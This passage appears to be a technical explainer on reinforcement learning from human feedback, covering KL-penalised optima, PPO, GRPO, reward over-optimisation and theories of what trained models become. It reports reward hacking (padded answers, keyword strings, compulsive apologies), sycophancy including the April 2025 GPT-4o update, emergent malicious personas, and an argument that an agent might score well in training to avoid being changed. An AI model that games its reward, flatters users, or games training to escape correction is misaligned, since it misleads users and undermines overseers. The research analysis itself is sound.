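| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | −0.100 | 0 |
| Optimum, beta 5 | 0.247 | 0.505 | 0.248 | −0.001 | 0.010 |
| Optimum, beta 1 | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 0.232 |
| Optimum, beta 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.248 | 0.020 | 0.712 | 0.722 |

An output becomes more likely than it was in the reference model exactly when its reward exceeds beta × log Z. This threshold is −0.051 at beta 5 and 0.143 at beta 1, so the padded summary (B), whose reward is always zero, gains slightly at beta 5 and loses at the lower settings. When beta is very high, the threshold is close to the reference model's average reward, so any output with an above-average reward gains probability. As beta approaches zero, the threshold approaches the highest available reward, until only the top-scoring output gains. At beta 0.1, A's probability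 is already above 0.999.

Real training often uses values of that size or smaller. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. At a beta of 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an output's odds against another by about 22,000. But any particular summary starts with a tiny probability, so a one-in-a-billion output is still very rare after that increase. For the style tasks, the team instead adjusted beta during training to reach a chosen divergence. Their target for happy continuations was 10 over 24 tokens, which would typically make each chosen token about one and a half times as likely as before.

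The ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(difference in reward / beta), whatever happens to the other outputs. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is fortunate because comparisons don't determine that constant. Doubling both the rewards and beta also leaves them unchanged, so a beta from one study means little in another unless the rewards are on the same scale. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that this property matters for how varied a trained model's answers remain.

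### PPO: many small steps from samples

For a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute P* directly. The three OpenAI studies approximated P* with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

In each round of PPO, the current policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished output, and the program subtracts beta times the log probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, token by token. Another network, the value model, serves as a learned baseline by predicting from each partial output how much reward is still to come. Each token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than the value model predicted, replaces the reward in a REINFORCE-style update.

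This process stops when all the outputs have the same penalised reward. Suppose training with beta at 1 has brought the probabilities of the three summaries to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A's reward of 1 becomes 1 − log(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.307. B's becomes 0.223, because B is now less likely than in the reference model, and C's becomes −0.595. The average, weighted by the current probabilities, is 0.093, so the next expected update raises the logits of A and B and lowers C's. At the optimum, all three penalised rewards equal 0.143, so none differs from the average and the expected update is zero.

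Generating outputs is expensive, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. The trouble is that after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the outputs. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token, it maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and (ratio confined to the range 1 − epsilon to 1 + epsilon) × advantage

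With epsilon at 0.2, if a token had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 does not increase the objective further. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability below 0.40 has no further benefit either. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped quantities matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the token with the positive advantage has dropped to 0.30, the clipped quantity is constant and its gradient is zero, but the unclipped quantity is smaller, so the objective uses it and the update pushes the probability back up. A token's probability can still move past the clipping limits, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

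On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without restraint, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, because of a very low score on one task. The best KL penalty gave an average of 0.74, but that penalty measured the distance from the policy that had collected the latest batch of data.

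Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but the next round starts from wherever the policy ended up, so a long series of clipped steps can still lead to gibberish. The penalty used with language models differs because it measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen reference model. The penalty, not clipping, therefore determines the optimum.

To measure how close PPO gets to the best achievable reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that reward for a small model by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(reward / beta). After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the estimated optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate would have required too many samples, because the continuations with the largest weights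 are too rare in the reference model's output.

### GRPO: a group average as the baseline

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive to train and store. It is also hard to train well, since the reward model normally scores only the finished output, while the value model has to make a prediction at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is

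(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in an output gets the same advantage, and the update still uses PPO's clipping. Suppose a group of ten summaries contains two As, five Bs and three Cs. The average reward is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the advantages are 1.57 for each A, 0.14 for each B and −1.29 for each C. If all ten summaries had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the reward part of the update.

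Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much the divergence penalty counts relative to the reward. Dividing by 0.7 has the same effect on this balance as multiplying beta by 0.7. When nearly all outputs for a prompt earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so the penalty counts for less. For a given beta, GRPO's target policy is therefore not quite the same as P*.

*DeepSeekMath* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 outputs per question and beta at 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training made only one update per batch, so the ratios were still 1 and clipping had no effect.

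In an iterated version, they retrained the reward model on fresh outputs and reset the reference model to the current policy before each new round of training. Resetting the reference lets the policy move further from the original model. If the rewards stayed the same, two rounds at beta 1, each trained to its optimum, would multiply each original probability by exp(reward) twice. The result would be the optimum for beta 0.5, which gives the three summaries probabilities of 0.732, 0.248 and 0.020.

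GRPO also moved the KL penalty out of the reward, where PPO subtracts it, and added an estimate of it directly to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this changes what the algorithm optimises. The divergence depends on the weights both through the probabilities of the sampled outputs and through which outputs the policy samples. Differentiating an estimate inside the loss captures only the first dependence, so GRPO's estimate of the divergence is right on average but its gradient is not.

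In a one-step problem, its slope is that of the KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order. For the three summaries, with beta at 1 and without dividing by the standard deviation, training would settle at probabilities of 0.514, 0.360 and 0.126 instead of 0.471, 0.433 and 0.096. The best summary would be favoured more, and the worst would be suppressed less.

A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), goes further, warning that with this estimator the penalty barely restrains the policy even at a reasonable beta. The three-summary example suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, though it may well be true of a policy that has already drifted far from the reference model. The estimator pulls the policy back mainly through outputs that have become rarer than in the reference model, and such a policy seldom samples them. In experiments with models of 7 and 8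 billion parameters, Shah and colleagues found that training with GRPO's version stayed stable, but that putting the plain log ratio in the reward, as PPO does, gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

In *Lecture 1* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert divides the years after ChatGPT into phases. Open models relied on supervised fine-tuning in 2023 and, in 2024, on direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model. In 2025 the emphasis moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. For 2026, Lambert lists training models to act as agents on tasks with many turns. Much of the comparison data now comes from AI judges.

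*Olmo 3* (2025), from an open project that publishes its methods in detail, uses all three of the earlier phases in order: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team measured gains at each stage and further gains from extending the reinforcement learning. They also trained a set of models by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. Researchers were still building on the three-stage recipe in October 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, followed it on Olmo 3 models, using GRPO with groups of eight for the last stage. The clipping limits were 0.2 below and 0.272 above, so a token's probability could rise more than it could fall.

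GRPO had been used on large models before that. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) used it for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's main model of the time, with a penalty against the reference model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also switched to GRPO for its 32-billion-parameter model, with 16 outputs per prompt and beta set to 0.1.

Recent papers differ in how they set the penalty. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) keeps beta at 0.04, the value from *DeepSeekMath*. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sets it to zero. The original reason for the penalty is weaker when a program checks answers, because this leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that a policy trained without the penalty usually stays fairly close to its starting point because it begins there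 and developers rarely train until it stops changing. Without the penalty, how far the policy moves depends on when developers stop training.

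## From 2022: higher scores without better answers

A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, so it matters how far a policy moves. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, along with all the traits those outputs tend to share. Judges may have chosen outputs for some of these traits, such as accuracy, while others, such as length or agreement with the user, may just have been more common among the outputs they chose.

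### Traits that rise with the reward

Let s stand for 1 / beta, so that s grows as beta falls. With Q for the reference model and Z for the rescaling constant, as before, the best policy P satisfies

log P(output) = log Q(output) + s × reward − log Z

As s grows, the first term stays fixed, the second changes at a rate equal to the output's reward, and log Z changes at a rate equal to the policy's average reward. The log probability therefore changes at a rate of reward minus average reward, and the probability itself at P(output) times that difference. To follow a trait such as word count, multiply each output's rate by its word count and add up the results:

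rate of change of average trait = sum over outputs of P(output) × (reward − average reward) × trait

This sum is the covariance of the trait and the reward under the current policy. It is positive whenever outputs with more of the trait tend to earn above-average rewards, whatever the reason. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the whole change in the trait's average from the reference model equals the covariance of the trait and exp(reward / beta) under the reference model, divided by Z.

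Suppose a model writes summaries that are accurate or inaccurate, and long or short. The reward is 1 for an accurate summary and 0 for an inaccurate one, regardless of length.

| | Reference model | Optimum, beta 1 | Limit as beta approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.80 |
| Accurate and short | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.20 |
| Inaccurate and long | 0.20 | 0.108 | 0 |
| Inaccurate and short | 0.30 | 0.161 | 0 |
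| All long summaries | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.80 |

Long summaries become more common because most accurate summaries happen to be long. The covariance of length and reward starts at 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10 and falls to 0.079 at beta 1. It reaches zero once every summary is accurate, so the share of long summaries stops rising at 80%.

Suppose judges care only about accuracy and toss a coin when two summaries are equally accurate. Given one long and one short summary from this model, they would pick the long one 71% of the time. Length is much easier to detect than accuracy, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score length itself.

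### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from PPO came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models in three settings, then compared the rewards of outputs from before and after training that were of similar length, grouped into bands of 20 tokens. Only 2% of the gain remained in general question answering, compared with 27% in conversation and 53% in technical question answering, where the figure was higher partly because answers were already close to the length limit.

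Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time in general question answering and 64% in conversation, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of the time in question answering and 52% in conversation. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty keeps the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it reaches the target length by writing more descriptively.

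Their countermeasures worked but made other results worse. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average answer in general question answering from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated judges preferred these answers to standard PPO's only 45% of the time. Balancing the comparisons by length lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Length is one of several such traits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. Across the five traits, the models' choices contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where more than half of their choices contradicted people's. Lists caused less disagreement because people liked them too.

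### The point where quality falls

The covariance rule also applies to true quality, which is a trait too. Average true quality rises while better outputs tend to score higher among the current policy's outputs, and falls once they tend to score lower.

This example adds a fourth output, D, to the three earlier summaries (A concise, B padded, C inaccurate). D is a string of repeated keywords that the reference model produces once in a thousand tries. C's probability drops to 0.299 so that the probabilities still sum to 1. People would score the four outputs 1, 0, −1 and −1. The reward model gives the first three the same scores but gives D a 3, because its training data contained nothing like D.

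| | Probability of D | Average learned score | Average true score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum, beta 1 | 1.7% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Optimum, beta 0.6 | 8.4% | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Optimum, beta 0.5 | 16.7% | 1.09 | 0.43 | 1.30 |
| Optimum, beta 1/3 | 64.1% | 2.24 | −0.32 | 4.19 |

The learned score rises with each row of the table, but true quality peaks near beta 0.6 and ends lower than it started. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

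Tracing the same curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

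They did this in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which makes the peak later and higher. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives peaks at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a / b − 1) for PPO. On the fitted curves, the improvement falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for PPO. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions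 for values up to 60,000.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better at the start. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the learned score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that the KL penalty result might depend on their training settings. Their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want, since the gold model is correct by definition.

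Newer models show the same pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In their theory, comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, so the most a policy can do is find the best of the responses inside it. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n responses exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log n. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

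square root of the smaller of log M and K

Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The peak gold scores fit this rule well, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm of M fit almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

Reward models that reason before scoring have not removed the problem either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), on validation tests they beat models that give only a score, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy trained against it apologised persistently until training collapsed. Over-optimization also happens without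 a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for PPO also fitted the results of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

### When a tiny change in the policy is enough

In Gao's experiments, quality fell only after the policy had moved some distance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the score can also rise without quality improving when the policy has hardly moved. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their result requires the errors in the reward to have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

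Suppose the chance that an output of the reference model scores above t is 1 / t³, for any t of at least 1. The average score is 1.5, and the outputs above t have an average score of 1.5t. Now suppose a policy raises the total probability of the outputs above t to 10 / t and lowers that of the rest, without changing the relative probabilities within either group. The outputs above t then contribute (10 / t) × 1.5t = 15 points to the average score, however high t is. Because the relative probabilities within each group are unchanged, the KL formula can treat each group as a single output.

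| Threshold t | Original probability above t | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | one in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence approaches zero. With a slightly larger share, 1 / t^0.8, the gain grows without limit and the divergence still approaches zero. If true quality has no heavy tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the extra score brings no real benefit. No value of beta prevents this, because Z is infinite and the formula for the best policy no longer defines one.

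With a light tail, the KL divergence required doesn't shrink towards zero as the threshold rises. If the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t), a 10-point gain from the same shift requires about 10 units of KL divergence at any high threshold. An upper limit on the reward also rules out unlimited gains. Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering beta can raise average quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit.

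The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. PPO would almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion output. The score distributions of real reward models also appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models gave roughly normally distributed scores to text written by a language model. A search for high-scoring token sequences found some, but they were so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

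This does not explain why quality fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors are not independent of quality. The features that earn a very high score by mistake may also make an answer worse, as with the keyword string D.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them, is the most closely studied unwanted trait. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance with reward is

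p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the probability of the trait. Suppose a user states a false belief, the model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, and at beta 1 the rate of agreement rises to 41%. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the rate would rise to 0.16%. Knowing the facts and sticking to them therefore gives a model considerable protection, as Shapira and colleagues point out.

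The evidence is mixed on whether human comparisons systematically favour agreeable responses over accurate ones, a common explanation for that half point that *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) repeats. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, then predicted the judges' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

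Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user deserved it. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so whether people prefer responses that agree with a mistaken user depends heavily on who is judging and what they have been asked to do.

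Winning more comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward, either. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections and 1% of the time against the tenth, they win 54% overall. But their average log odds of winning are slightly negative, so a Bradley-Terry model that fits these choices gives corrections the higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common as n grew, and on the others it made sycophancy less common, so the overall effect can be to increase or decrease sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly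 mixed results. Best-of-n sampling with the preference model behind Claude 2 reduced two kinds of sycophancy, whereas some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

AI judges can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained one small Llama model on instructions that emphasised the value and another on instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the two groups' rates of unwarranted agreement were 39.9% and 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points, up from 0.34 after 10 steps. The team had chosen values likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones produced differences in both directions.

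### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

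Automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' judgement and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

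In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That fits the covariance rule, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

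Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 later models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on prompts designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Remedies and their measured effects

One approach is to repair the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version loses. The model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a general test of reward models. Sharma and colleagues left the Claude 2 preference model unchanged but added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-n sampling then produced more truthful answers. Without that request, when they sampled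 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the preference model still picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, while a perfect judge would have had to do so for about 25%.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by b × d × log k if the fitted PPO curve applies anew in each of k equal rounds of retraining, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing returns. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also lists combining several reward models and constraining the optimization as options.

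A third approach changes the reward for one specific failure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* splits the GRPO reward into five parts, including one for factual correctness and one for resisting pressure from the user. Its results concern users who claim authority, and it does not claim to eliminate sycophancy in general. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. In the example above, the penalty is half a point and lowers the rate of agreement from 41% back to 30%. They have not tested this correction in training. It needs an automatic detector of agreement, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

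## From 2022: is the trained model a reward seeker or a reweighted predictor?

The training equations describe only how probabilities change, but researchers often write that a policy "exploits" its reward model or "learns to game" a detector, which suggests an agent that wants a high score. Since 2022, people have described the trained model in four main ways: as an agent that pursues reward, as a collection of computations that past rewards have strengthened, as a Bayesian update of the reference model, and as a character that the model could imitate before preference training. These descriptions lead to different predictions mainly for situations that training didn't cover.

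### Reward as a goal, or as a force on the weights

One argument for the reward-seeker view is that enough training on varied tasks should favour a policy that works out how the reward model will score its outputs and then produces whatever scores best. Such a policy will do at least as well as one that simply tries to do the task, and better wherever the scoring is wrong. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist known as Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The game-playing program AlphaZero is a clear case, because it searches ahead for moves that lead to a win. Another argument is that a capable agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, even if it doesn't value reward for its own sake, because a low score would lead the algorithm to change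 the agent.

Alex Turner argued against this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. In REINFORCE and PPO, however, reward is a multiplier in the update to the weights and need not be an input to the policy. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the output, which might be an attempt to help the user, a memorised phrase or a plan to raise the score. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods like these, excluding planners such as AlphaZero.

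The two sides are partly talking about different things, the training algorithm and the policy it produces. The algorithm pushes the weights towards a higher average reward, as Williams proved for REINFORCE. This doesn't imply that the finished policy represents reward internally and chooses outputs to get it. Turner's argument doesn't rule out such a policy, though, because if a plan to raise the score produced a successful output, the update strengthens that plan.

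### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley proposed a different reading in 2022, based on Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty has the same form. It multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(reward / beta), then rescales. The reference model therefore supplies the prior, and exp(reward / beta) corresponds to the probability of the evidence.

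The three example summaries have rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting 1 from each reward leaves the optimum unchanged and makes every factor at most 1, so the factors can serve as probabilities of keeping a summary. With beta at 1, they are 1 for A (concise), 0.368 for B (padded) and 0.135 for C (inaccurate). A filter that draws summaries from the reference model and keeps every A, 36.8% of the Bs and 13.5% of the Cs would keep about 42% of what it draws. The kept summaries would be 47.1% A, 43.3% B and 9.6% C. This is exactly the optimum at beta 1, so a perfectly trained policy would write summaries in these proportions without the filter.

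This equivalence is a theorem for any beta above zero, provided that Z is finite. But exp(reward / beta) is the probability of some evidence only by definition, and no observation determines beta. Halving beta squares every factor, which has the same effect as updating on a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength. The theorem describes the optimum, and the trained network may be unable to represent that optimum or may stop short of it, as Ziegler's policies did. If beta is zero, as in some recent recipes, the objective contains no prior.

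Without the penalty, the ideal policy would produce only the highest-scoring output. Korbak and his co-authors regarded this as a failure even when that output really is the best, and suggested that reinforcement learning may therefore be the wrong framework for aligning language models.

Several replies on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, disputed this. One argued that a good policy often shouldn't be random, because a model should give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. A developer who wants ten different drafts could reward difference directly, for example by rewarding a solution as if all previous attempts had failed. Staying close to web text is an indirect way to get variety. Another participant defended staying close to web text, arguing that it limits the damage when people can't judge the outputs well. The dispute is partly about whether one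 wants a decision-maker or a model of a range of texts. A question about a drug dose calls for less variety than a request for a story.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, applies the idea of updating to characters instead of outputs. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training brings out and refines one of these, which the paper calls the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

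They use this to explain a surprising result. Models trained to insert security flaws into code without being asked have expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broad change didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

Suppose a model gives 99% probability to a competent, honest character who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 1% to a malicious one who writes it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the malicious character rises to 48% after one insecure program and 99% after two. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters comply equally often, the program isn't evidence for either character, so the probability of the malicious one stays at 1%.

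Marks and colleagues also consider the stricter claim that fine-tuning only conditions the original predictor in this way, and judge it somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user's unfinished message described a coin toss that would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers on heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water on tails. Claude continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Someone predicting a fair coin has no reason to favor either result, so training had changed more than the text the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

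### How much variety the optimum keeps

The formula for the optimum also determines how varied a perfectly trained policy's answers would be. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with common settings they would not vary at all. Mode collapse is when a policy concentrates on one or a few of many good outputs. Their argument uses the fact that the optimum multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by exp(difference in reward / beta).

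Suppose the reference model gives output X a probability of 0.20 and output Y a probability of 0.02. The table shows the odds between them at the optimum.

| Beta | Equal rewards | Y's reward is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 for X | 9 to 1 for X |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 for X | 3.7 to 1 for X |
| 0.043 | 10 to 1 for X | about even |
| 0.01 | 10 to 1 for X | 2,200 to 1 for Y |
| 0.001 | 10 to 1 for X | 2.7 × 10^42 to 1 for Y |

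When two outputs have equal rewards, as they usually do when a program marks answers right or wrong, no value of beta makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other. When the rewards differ even slightly, a small beta greatly increases the odds of the output with the higher reward. At beta 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies those odds by exp(100). On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that judges pick the better output only 52.5% of the time.

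*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every output that has one under the reference model, and infers that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the inference fails in practice because a probability can be nonzero and still be so small, such as 10^−43, that nobody will ever sample the output.

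GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, the algorithm picks the one the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor. Every good output then receives this reward:

anchor's reward + beta × (log reference probability of anchor − log reference probability of output)

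If X and Y both earn a reward of 1 and beta is 0.1, X is the anchor and Y's reward rises to 1.23. This increase exactly offsets X starting out ten times as likely as Y. If beta is 0.001, the increase is only 0.0023. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

The team tested MARA on three kinds of task. In the simplest, a 3-billion-parameter model had to produce 1 or 2 at random and earned the same reward for either. In all but one run with ordinary training, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. In many runs with MARA, it produced both about equally often and still got the format right.

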